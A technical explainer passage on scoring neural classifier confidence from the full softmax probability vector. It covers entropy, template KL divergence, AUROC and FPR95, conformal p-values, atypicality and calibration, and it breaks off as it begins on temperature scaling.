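# Using the unusualness of a predicted probability vector as a confidence measure for neural classifiers

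## The probability vector and the two questions asked of it

A neural classifier is a network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 for scans of handwriting. For each input, it outputs a *probability vector*, which contains one non-negative number per class. These numbers add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest number, called the *top-class probability*. Papers usually call this number the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. People commonly read it as the classifier's confidence that the prediction is right.

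A confidence measure that reads only one entry of the probability vector ignores all the others. A *full-vector score* uses the whole vector. It might measure how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, how far the vector is from those usual for the predicted class, or how closely it resembles vectors that accompanied earlier mistakes. Engineers want such scores to catch predictions that are likely to be wrong and to catch inputs of a kind that never appeared in training. These two uses are easy to confuse, and they can call for opposite scores.

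### From logits to a point in a triangle

The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probability vector (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The prediction is "cat", with top-class probability 0.665. Adding 10 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the vector does not change. The probability vector therefore preserves the gaps between the logits but not their overall level.

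Because the entries sum to 1, every vector this classifier can output is a point in a triangle with one corner per class. One class has all the probability at each corner, and each class has a third at the centre. The vectors that give "cat" a probability of 0.6 all have the same top-class probability, but they lie along a line parallel to the dog–horse edge, running from (0.6, 0.4, 0) through (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.6, 0, 0.4). At either end of the line, one other class has all of the remaining 0.4, and in the middle the two other classes share it equally. With more classes, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called the probability simplex, and the top-class probability determines less and less of a vector's position in it.

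Two standard quantities describe a position in the simplex. *Entropy*, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures spread. It is 0 at a corner and reaches its maximum at the centre, where it is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three classes. It separates the vectors on that line, giving 0.67 for (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 0.95 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), measures how far a vector p lies from a reference vector q, and is 0 only when the two are equal. If the reference is the centre of the simplex, the divergence for K classes is ln K minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy. A different reference, such as the average vector for a class, gives a different order.

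Two more scores appear in nearly every comparison, and both are computed from the logits instead of the probability vector. The *maximum logit* is the largest zₖ. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed treating a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The *energy score* of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is −ln Σ exp(zₖ), and a high value is a sign of an unfamiliar input. Both scores depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels. In the cat example, adding 10 to every logit raises the maximum logit from 2 to 12 and lowers the energy from −2.41 to −12.41, but leaves the probability vector unchanged.

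Liu and colleagues also derive that the logarithm of the top-class probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy (in the example, 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, which is ln 0.665). They use two real images to illustrate the information lost when logits are converted to probabilities. One came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes on which their network had trained, and the other showed a house number. The top-class probabilities were 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. No score computed from the full probability vector can recover anything the level of the logits reveals about familiarity.

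### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

*Error detection*, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, means ranking familiar inputs by how likely the predicted class is to be wrong. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means separating inputs like the training data from inputs of another kind, usually from classes absent from training. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) presented the two problems together and tested one score on both, and much of the later work has done the same.

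*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives two cases that show how error detection differs from OOD detection. In the first, a digit classifier receives a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7. An error detector should flag it because the prediction may well be wrong, but an OOD detector should not, because the input is ordinary handwriting. In the second, the classifier receives a picture of a shirt. A score that measures only how unlike the training images an input looks will flag the shirt and pass the scrawl, which is correct for OOD detection but leaves the doubtful digit undetected. The paper uses the usual terms *aleatoric* for uncertainty where classes overlap and *epistemic* for uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge of the input.

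The conflict gets worse as the number of classes grows. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many of ImageNet's thousand fine-grained classes look alike, so a familiar photograph can get a low top-class probability merely because its exact class is hard to tell.

Even with perfect knowledge, the two tasks would require different scores. The chance of an error on a familiar input is one minus the true probability of the predicted class. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the ideal score for OOD detection as the input's density among OOD inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. This ratio does not involve class labels.

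Experiments support this. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores by the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. For an image classifier trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, top-class probability gave 1.4% on ordinary test images, and a score based on distance in the network's internal features gave 2.1%. When they added CIFAR-10 images, whose classes the network had never trained on, and removed the familiar images it got wrong, the distance score did better, with 21.9% against 23.8% for top-class probability. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular OOD methods make error detection worse, and attributed this to lower confidence on familiar inputs that the classifier gets right.

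Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods built on predictive uncertainty conflate being uncertain with being OOD, and that the resulting mistakes are irreducible, even with larger models and more data. The scrawled digit shows why this could be so, since even a better classifier should be unsure about it.

One practical answer is to use two scores instead of one. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if it passes two thresholds, one on an OOD score and one on top-class probability. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with *near-OOD* inputs, which closely resemble the training data, and *far-OOD* inputs, such as textures and house numbers, which do not. On far-OOD data, the average share of accepted inputs that were either errors or OOD fell from 36.8% with top-class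 probability alone to 31.3% with the best second score. On near-OOD data, it fell only from 20.2% to 19.6%. Their measure uses the best pair of thresholds at each acceptance level, so adding a second score cannot make the result worse, which makes the near-OOD gain look even smaller.

### AUROC and FPR95 on six inputs

Most results in this field come as one of two numbers, and a toy example is the quickest way to see what they mean. Suppose the cat–dog–horse classifier receives these six inputs:

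| Input | Kind | Top-class probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | familiar | 0.99 | right |
| Clear photo of a horse | familiar | 0.97 | right |
| Blurred photo of a cat | familiar | 0.60 | wrong |
| Zebra | OOD | 0.90 | no right answer exists |
| Bicycle | OOD | 0.70 | no right answer exists |
| Television static | OOD | 0.40 | no right answer exists |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 50%. For OOD detection, the OOD inputs are the positive cases, and inputs with a lower top-class probability rank higher. The example has nine pairs of one OOD and one familiar input. The zebra's top-class probability is lower than the clear cat's and the horse's but higher than the blurred cat's, so two of its three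 pairs are ranked correctly. Two of the bicycle's pairs and all three of the static's are also ranked correctly, which makes seven out of nine, an AUROC of 78%.

Error detection uses only the three familiar inputs, with the wrong prediction, the blurred cat, as the positive case. Its score is lower than those of the two correct predictions, so the AUROC is 100%. The OOD AUROC would also be 100% if the blurred cat were removed from the familiar group. Real data behave similarly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every OOD method in its CIFAR-10 tests was significantly better at telling OOD inputs from correctly classified images than from misclassified ones. Anyone comparing two OOD figures needs to know whether the familiar group included inputs the classifier got wrong.

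*FPR95* is the false-positive rate, the share of negative cases that set off the alarm, when the threshold is just loose enough to catch 95% of the positive cases. With three positives, 95% means all three. To catch the zebra, the alarm has to go off at 0.90 and below. That also catches the blurred cat, so FPR95 is one in three (33%). The familiar inputs could equally be the positive cases. The threshold then has to accept everything from 0.60 up to include the blurred cat, which also lets in the zebra and the bicycle, so FPR95 is 67%. AUROC does not change under this swap, because reversing both the labels and the score leaves each pair in the same order.

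Published work uses both conventions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count OOD inputs as positive and report an average FPR95 of 34.9% for top-class probability on a CIFAR-10 network. Liu and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive and report 51.0% for the same score on a similar network. The OOD test sets also differ, so the gap between the figures means very little. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) rightly criticizes papers for citing one another's results while switching between the two conventions without saying so.

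### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel started from a simple observation: the top-class probability tends to be higher when the classifier is right than when it is wrong or when the input is OOD. So they used it directly as a detector, with no further training. Their networks were a small fully connected one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a wide residual network for each of the two CIFAR sets. For error detection they found:

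| Dataset | Test error | AUROC | Mean top-class probability of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87 | 66% |

These are strong figures for a score that needs no extra computation, though AUROC makes it look better than it is when errors are rare. The same experiments also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over all thresholds. For errors on MNIST it was 48, against 1.7 for guessing. That is a large improvement, but catching nearly all the mistakes would still mean many false alarms for each real one.

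The AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs was 95 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, 91 for CIFAR-100 against the same scenes, and 85 for MNIST against letters in printed typefaces. Near-OOD inputs were much harder to detect. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61 against weblogs, whose style is close to newswire.

When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed the MNIST classifier images of random Gaussian noise, the mean top-class probability was 91%, higher than the 86% average for digits it misclassified. Taken at face value, 91% means that the classifier has almost certainly recognised a digit. But the AUROC for telling digits from this noise was 90, so in about nine out of ten pairs of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top-class probability.

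The two findings are compatible because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If most digits score 0.99 or above, noise at 0.91 is easy to pick out, even though 0.91 is far too high a confidence for noise. Squaring every top-class probability would turn 0.91 into 0.83 and leave AUROC and FPR95 unchanged. Such a score is useful to an engineer who sets the threshold using familiar inputs, but an engineer who reads 91% as the chance of being right will trust predictions made on noise. Calibration, which is how well the value matches the actual frequency of correct answers, is a separate property.

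The ranking of predictions by confidence can also depend on differences in probability small enough to be lost in rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that one large image classifier assigned top-class probabilities so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of them to exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, this rounding alone lowered the error-detection AUROC from 94.9 to under 86.

It has held up well as a baseline. Pearce and colleagues surveyed published OOD results five years later and found that scores of this kind achieved 75% to 99% AUROC, with purpose-built modifications typically adding only one to five points. Jaeger and colleagues found no method from the literature that beat it across a realistic range of failures, although OOD methods did better when inputs came from entirely new classes.

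In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported an early attempt to use the rest of the vector. They scored predictions by KL divergence from the uniform vector, which amounts to using entropy, and found that its AUROCs were highly correlated with those of the top-class probability. This is discouraging but far from decisive, because two scores' AUROCs can rise and fall together across datasets while one stays a few points higher, and because entropy does not depend on which classes share the leftover probability. Two photographs may both be classified as "cat" at 0.6, one with the remaining 0.4 all on "dog" and the other with it split evenly between "dog" and "horse". What, if anything, can we learn from those other entries about whether "cat" is wrong, or whether the photograph shows any of the three animals?

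## What it can mean for a probability vector to be unusual

A probability vector is unusual only relative to some reference. Published scores use four: the uniform vector, a vector with all its probability on one class, the average vector for each class, and the full range of vectors that the classifier produces on familiar data. The same vector can be ordinary relative to one of these and very unusual relative to another.

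### Four references and the data they need

The *uniform vector*, which gives every class the same probability, requires no data. It is the reference for entropy and for generalized entropy, a related score that gives small probabilities more weight. With this reference, a prediction is suspect when it is close to the uniform vector, because an input that matches no class should in principle get equal probabilities. However, Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that even OOD inputs seldom get a uniform vector, because softmax is a smooth approximation of a function that picks out the largest logit.

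A vector with *all its probability on one class* is a corner of the simplex, and it requires no data either. If the corner for class k goes first in the KL formula and the classifier's vector p goes second, the divergence is −ln pₖ. The nearest corner is the one for the predicted class, and the distance to it ranks inputs exactly as the top-class probability does. Other distances, such as Euclidean distance, can rank inputs differently. The Euclidean distance to the first corner is 0.57 from (0.6, 0.4, 0) but only 0.49 from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the second vector counts as more certain, whereas entropy ranks it as less certain.

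*Class templates* depend on how a particular classifier usually behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed them because classifiers tend to predict some classes with high confidence and others with low confidence, and the shape of the vector often depends on the class. To build the template for "cat", one runs the classifier on held-out inputs (familiar inputs not used in training) and averages the probability vectors of those it classifies as cats. A new vector's score is its smallest KL divergence to any template, a method they call KL matching. The held-out inputs need no labels because they are grouped by predicted class. The cat template therefore describes the vectors that usually accompany the prediction "cat", including those from any dogs misclassified as cats.

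*Igeood* (2022) instead computes a centre for each class from the training data and measures the distance to each centre with the Fisher-Rao distance, 2 arccos Σ √(pₖqₖ), which is symmetric, unlike KL divergence. Summing the distances to all the centres gave slightly better OOD detection than taking the smallest.

The *density of held-out vectors*, meaning how often the classifier produces vectors close to the one in question, is the hardest reference to estimate. It takes many more held-out inputs than an average does, and estimating it gets harder as the number of classes grows. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) used the Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over the simplex. It has one parameter αₖ per class, and its log density is a constant plus Σ (αₖ − 1) ln pₖ.

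Their classes were geometric transformations. They took images of a single type of object, such as dogs, applied dozens of transformations to each image, and trained a classifier to recognise which one had been applied. They then fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the vectors for each transformation and scored a new image by the total log density of its vectors. A much simpler score, the average probability given to the transformation actually applied, did only slightly worse, so most of the signal came from one entry per vector. But that entry was the one for the correct class, which is unknown when an ordinary classifier is in use.

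Unusualness can also be measured by the distance to stored examples instead of by fitting a distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example, either overall or within one class, as a substitute for density. It compares logit vectors, so the score also reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

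### A worked example with cats, dogs and trucks

Suppose a classifier often confuses cats with dogs but hardly ever confuses either with trucks. Its templates over (cat, dog, truck) are (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for cat, (0.28, 0.70, 0.02) for dog and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) for truck. Here are three vectors that all predict "cat", with entropy and KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

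| Vector | Top-class probability | Entropy | KL divergence to nearest template |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0 |
| b = (0.70, 0.02, 0.28) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| c = (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Vectors a and b contain the same numbers in a different order, so top-class probability, entropy and any other *permutation-invariant score* (one that ignores which class holds which probability) give them the same value. Their divergences from the nearest template differ. Vector a is the cat template, so its divergence is 0. The cat template is also the nearest one to b, and the three terms of the divergence are 0 for cat, 0.02 ln(0.02/0.28) = −0.05 for dog and 0.28 ln(0.28/0.02) = 0.74 for truck. Vector b is unusual almost entirely because "truck" has fourteen times its usual probability, and the low probability of "dog" has little effect on the divergence.

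Vector c is by far the most confident of the three, yet it scores 0.25, because predictions of "cat" normally put a fair amount of probability on "dog" and c puts almost none there. If the probabilities are accurate, "cat" is wrong 4% of the time for c and 30% for a. Someone who reviewed the most unusual predictions first would start with b, even though b is no more likely to be wrong than a. They would then check c before a, which is the wrong order for catching errors.

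Unusualness, uncertainty and correctness are three different properties. Uncertainty can be computed from the vector alone, unusualness also requires a reference, and correctness depends on the true class. This classifier often mistakes dogs for cats, so a dog misclassified as a cat would probably produce a vector close to a, which is typical even though the prediction is wrong. Vector b is unusual, but it might come from a good photograph of a cat sitting on a truck.

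A template is also an average, so it can fall where there are no data. Suppose half of the held-out "cat" predictions came with the vector (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the other half with (0.50, 0.48, 0.02). Their average is the cat template, which equals a. So a has a template score of 0 even though the classifier never produced it on the held-out data, while the two vectors it did produce score 0.13 and 0.09. A density reference swaps the order of a and c, though b remains the most unusual. The straight-line distance to the nearest of these held-out vectors is 0.08 for c, 0.28 for a and 0.33 for b.

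### What remains with two classes

With two classes, the top-class probability m determines the whole vector, because the other entry must be 1 − m. The *margin*, the gap between the two largest probabilities, is 2m − 1. *Gini impurity*, 1 − Σ pₖ², is the chance that two random draws from the vector give different classes, and here it equals 2m(1 − m). Entropy is −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m). As m rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin rises steadily and the other two fall steadily, so all three rank inputs by confidence exactly as m does.

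This result is familiar in active learning, where a program uses such scores to choose which examples a person should label next. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) plots top-class probability, margin and entropy for two classes and concludes that they perform identically. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) reports the same result and adds that the scores behave differently with more classes.

These scores all rank predictions in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95, but their values differ. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates entropy as ln 2 minus half the squared margin. This approximation is close for uncertain predictions (at m = 0.75 it gives 0.568, and the true value is 0.562) but poor for confident ones (at m = 1 it gives 0.19 instead of 0).

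Entropy can therefore have an advantage over top-class probability only when there are at least three classes. For example, (0.55, 0.45, 0) has a lower top-class probability and a smaller margin than (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), but it also has lower entropy (0.69 against 0.95) and lower Gini impurity.

Class templates can rank predictions differently from the top-class probability, even with only two classes. Suppose a spam filter's templates over (genuine, spam) are (0.95, 0.05) for genuine mail and (0.30, 0.70) for spam. A message with the vector (0.30, 0.70) scores 0 and one with (0.05, 0.95) scores 0.20, so the more confident prediction of spam is the more unusual one. For predictions of genuine mail, the less confident one is more unusual, since (0.95, 0.05) scores 0 and (0.70, 0.30) scores 0.32.

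The disagreement persists if the templates are mirror images, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The score is 0 when the top-class probability is 0.9 and grows in both directions, reaching 0.071 at both 0.99 and 0.77. If the filter's probabilities are accurate, it is wrong one time in a hundred at 0.99 and nearly one time in four at 0.77. In a two-class problem, the only information the templates can add to m is which class the prediction favours. That could help if the filter is overconfident about spam but not about genuine mail. Otherwise, the templates only rearrange the ranking that m already gives, which makes it worse for detecting errors.

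### Turning a score into a percentile or a p-value

A template score of 0.69 cannot be interpreted without seeing other scores from the same classifier. In *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, Martin and Elster (2020) replace a score with the share of held-out inputs that score lower. This share lies between 0 and 1, and rescaling the score or taking its logarithm does not change it. Unlike AUROC, it can also be used to compare different scores on a single input. For example, if a photograph is at the 75th percentile for entropy and the 99th for template score, its template score is unusually high but its entropy is not.

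A *p-value* is almost the same count taken from the other end. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it for scores where low values are suspicious. For a score such as KL divergence, where high values are suspicious, it becomes

p-value = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out inputs. If 4 out of 999 held-out inputs score 0.69 or more, then b has a p-value of 5/1000, or 0.005. The added 1 counts the new input itself. If that input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1. The chance of a p-value of t or less is then at most t, and *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) notes that, without ties, it falls short of t only by rounding to a multiple of 1/(n + 1). An alarm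 that goes off at 0.05 or below will go off for about 5% of familiar inputs. Small held-out sets limit this, however. With 19 inputs, the p-value can never be below 0.05.

The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets one might have collected, and an engineer has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, measured how much the rate varies between held-out sets. They split about 530,000 images of house numbers into 53 held-out sets of 10,000 and, for each set, checked how many of the remaining images got a p-value of 0.1 or less. The rates scattered around 10%, as expected from theory, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The same theory gives a standard deviation of about 3 points for a held-out set of 99 images, so a nominal 10% could easily be 13%. Bates and colleagues construct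 a stricter p-value that is valid for at least a chosen share of held-out sets, though using it sometimes means missing more outliers.

They also warn against treating the p-values of many inputs as independent, because all of them depend on the same held-out set. Fisher's combination test, a standard method, pools p-values to test whether a whole batch is familiar. For large samples, if the batch is three times the size of the held-out set, the test's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

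Outliers in the held-out set cause the opposite problem by making p-values too cautious. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that these outliers tend to take the top ranks, so a new outlier no longer stands out. In the example, ten stray images among the 999, all scoring above 0.69, would raise b's p-value from 0.005 to about 0.015.

Researchers still do not always take this step. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) explores p-values in an appendix but reports its main results with the raw energy score.

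A p-value of 0.005 means that about one familiar input in 200 would score this high. It is not the probability that the input is familiar. *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017) makes the general point that a p-value describes how data relate to a hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is true. The probability that an input is OOD also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and that an alarm that flags p-values of 0.05 or below catches 60 of them. The alarm will also flag about 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only about 11% of the flagged inputs will be OOD.

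The p-value is even less related to whether the prediction is correct, because the held-out inputs include ones that the classifier got wrong. Vector a has the lowest possible score, so every held-out input scores at least as high and the vector's p-value is 1, but "cat" would still be wrong 30% of the time.

### Unusual outputs and unusual inputs

The four references all measure whether the *output* is unusual. Engineers usually worry about unusual *inputs*, and a network can easily turn a strange image into an ordinary vector. In an example from Martin and Elster, a classifier for six kinds of scene correctly classified a photograph of the sea, with a stated chance of error (one minus the top-class probability) of 1.2%. When they inverted the green colour channel, the prediction stayed "sea" and the stated chance of error rose to 14.1%, which seems sensible. When they instead added random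 noise to the original, the prediction changed to "forest", with a stated chance of error of only 2.1%. The other five classes share that 2.1%, so their probabilities can give very little sign that anything is wrong.

Their own measure uses gradients to estimate how much a small change to the network's weights would alter its output, and it put the noisy image at the 97th percentile. Across the test set, inverting the green channel cut the classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 30%, yet entropy distinguished the inverted images from the originals with an AUROC of only 63%, compared with 76% for the gradient measure. But when they added more and more noise to a photograph of a street, the top-class probability eventually came so close to 1 that all the measures they were tracking, including this one, fell towards zero.

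Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, ask whether a given level of confidence is less trustworthy when the input is unusual. They define the *atypicality* of an input x as −max log P(x | y), where the maximum is over the classes y, so an input is atypical if it is improbable under every class. These probabilities are unknown for real images, so they estimate them by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class's training examples, using the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They do not use the probability vector to measure atypicality.

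Atypicality helps distinguish different reasons for the same confidence. One of their examples is a picture that could be either a hog or a comic book. The training data contains plenty of both, so the classifier's low confidence reflects a real ambiguity. Another is a toy hog, unlike anything in the training data, for which the classifier's high confidence may not be justified. When they grouped predictions by confidence and atypicality, predictions for atypical inputs were less accurate than those for typical inputs with similar confidence, so the classifier was more overconfident about atypical inputs.

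They also prove a related result for logistic regression with two classes and Gaussian data, where atypicality is half the squared distance from the centre. Average overconfidence increases with atypicality, and the gap is larger when there are fewer training examples. The theorem averages over levels of confidence, so the evidence for a difference at equal confidence comes from the experiments.

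*Temperature scaling*, a common calibration method, divides all the logits by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted the constant separately for groups of inputs with different atypicality, the more atypical groups needed larger constants, which lower confidence more. A single constant can improve calibration on average and still make it worse for some groups. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) similarly found that 504 public ImageNet models were more overconfident about inputs from sparse regions of the data, and that existing calibration methods did not remove the difference.

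More recent work suggests that atypicality explains only part of miscalibration. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a model to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors within each neighbourhood. They applied this to twelve large language models on four benchmarks and often found that a model was overconfident on some groups of inputs and underconfident on others. These errors can cancel out and make a model look well calibrated overall. Some combinations of model and benchmark, however, had much the same bias throughout.

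These findings are evidence about unusual inputs, which the researchers identified without using the probability vector, so they do not support full-vector scores. With two classes, the confidence and the predicted class determine the whole vector, so anything that atypicality adds to them must come from outside the vector. With more classes, the smaller probabilities might reflect some of an input's atypicality, but these experiments do not measure how much.

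Measuring the input directly does not always work either. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) argues that near-OOD inputs activate a network's class-specific features much as familiar inputs do, so the usual feature-based measures can barely tell them apart. A wolf shown to the cat–dog–truck classifier might produce internal features and a probability vector that are both typical of a dog.

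## When the largest probability already says everything about error

A short argument suggests that, for error detection, everything in the vector except its largest entry is worthless:

1. Suppose the classifier is *fully calibrated*. This means that among all the inputs that get the vector p, each class k is the true one with frequency pₖ.
2. Then the chance that a prediction is right, given the whole vector, equals the top-class probability.
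3. No score detects errors better than the chance of being right.

So no function of the vector can beat the top-class probability, whether it is entropy, a template score or a network trained on thousands of past mistakes. This reasoning is valid, but it assumes full calibration, which is much stronger than what people usually mean when they call a classifier calibrated.

### Why the conclusion follows

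If a fully calibrated classifier outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first class is the true one for 70% of the inputs with that vector. The classifier predicts the first class, so its prediction is right for 70% of those inputs.

The claim about ranking goes back to C. K. Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss of c. Accepting a prediction that has a chance r of being right gives an expected loss of 1 − r, so accepting is better when 1 − r is less than c, and declining is better when it is more. Making the better choice for every vector minimizes the total expected loss, because the total is the sum over vectors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) adds that when the two losses are equal, either choice is optimal. With c = 0.2, the rule accepts predictions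 whose chance of being right is above 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

AUROC needs a separate step because it compares pairs of predictions, counting only pairs where one is wrong and the other right. Take two predictions with chances r and s of being right, where r < s. The first is wrong and the second right with probability (1 − r)s, and the reverse happens with probability (1 − s)r. The difference is s − r, which is positive, so it is always better to treat the first as more suspect. With chances of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.06. A score that orders every pair this way has the highest possible AUROC.

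The conclusion applies only to scores computed from the vector. Two inputs can have identical vectors but different chances of being classified correctly, and a score that also uses the network's internal features may tell them apart. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts inputs in order of their true chance of being classified correctly. They found that only calibration methods with access to richer features meaningfully improved the real classifiers' ordering.

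Full calibration also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If half of all photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses, a classifier that outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every photograph is fully calibrated, but its AUROC for errors is 50%. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, use such a constant prediction to show why calibration error alone is a misleading target. Even an excellent classifier could be calibrated by replacing all its vectors with this one. The argument would still hold for the new vectors, but a score computed from the old ones would rank errors much better than the new largest probability. More generally, whenever recalibration maps different vectors to the same one, the original vectors may contain information about errors that the calibrated ones have lost.

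The argument also holds without full calibration, as long as the chance of being right rises with the top-class probability and depends on nothing else in the vector. A classifier that is right 80% of the time when its top-class probability is 0.9, and 70% of the time when it is 0.8, is overconfident, but that probability can still give the best possible ranking of its predictions.

### Top-class calibration is too weak

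Most work on calibration aims at *top-class calibration*, which requires only that a classifier be correct on a fraction q of the inputs to which it assigns top-class probability q. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski et al., 2025) describes kinds of calibration by how they group inputs. The probabilities only have to be right on average within each group. Top-class calibration groups all inputs with the same top-class probability, even if the rest of their vectors differ, while full calibration groups only inputs with identical vectors.

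Errors can be unevenly distributed within the larger groups. Suppose every input has a top-class probability of 0.7, and there are only two vectors:

| Vector | Share of inputs | Predictions that are right | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.30, 0) | half | 60% | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | half | 80% | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The top-class probability is 70% for every input, and 70% of the predictions are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But every pair of right and wrong predictions is tied, so its AUROC is 50%.

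A score that ranks the first vector as more suspect does better. Errors with the first vector make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the inputs, and errors with the second make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so two thirds of the wrong predictions have the first vector. Of the right predictions, four sevenths have the second vector. A random wrong prediction therefore ranks as more suspect than a random right one with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21. In another 10/21 of pairs, both predictions have the same vector, and these ties count one half. The AUROC is 8/21 + 5/21 = 13/21, or about 62%.

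Margin ranks the two vectors correctly and gets the 62%. Entropy ranks the second vector as more uncertain and gets only 38%, which is worse than guessing. If the two vectors' accuracies were swapped, entropy would get 62% and margin 38%, and the top class would still be perfectly calibrated. The shape of the vector can therefore help even when the top class is calibrated, but labelled data is needed to find out which shape is the bad one.

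Recalibrating the classifier would give the same improvement. With enough labelled examples, one could replace the vectors with the observed class frequencies, perhaps (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The classifier would then be fully calibrated on these inputs, and its top-class probability alone would reach 62%. If a full-vector score detects errors better than the top-class probability, the vectors must be miscalibrated in a way that one could, in principle, correct directly.

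Having only two classes reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because errors can still depend on which class the classifier predicts, as with the spam filter that is overconfident only when it predicts spam.

With three or more classes, the smaller probabilities can be very wrong without affecting top-class calibration. Kubaty and colleagues prove this by taking a class that is sometimes the true one and moving almost all of its probability to other classes that the classifier did not predict. This leaves the top-class probability unchanged, and therefore top-class calibration too, but it can make the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, arbitrarily large.

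*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) calls stronger forms of calibration "both difficult and useless" for deciding which predictions to accept. They are difficult because almost no two inputs to a thousand-class model get the same vector, so nobody can measure class frequencies separately for each vector. But calling them useless goes too far, because in the example, an engineer who accepted half of the predictions could get 80% of them right by using the shape of the vector, compared with 70% by using the top-class probability.

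### What temperature scaling corrects

The usual way to calibrate a trained classifier is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced for this purpose. As noted earlier, it divides all the logits by one positive constant, the temperature T:

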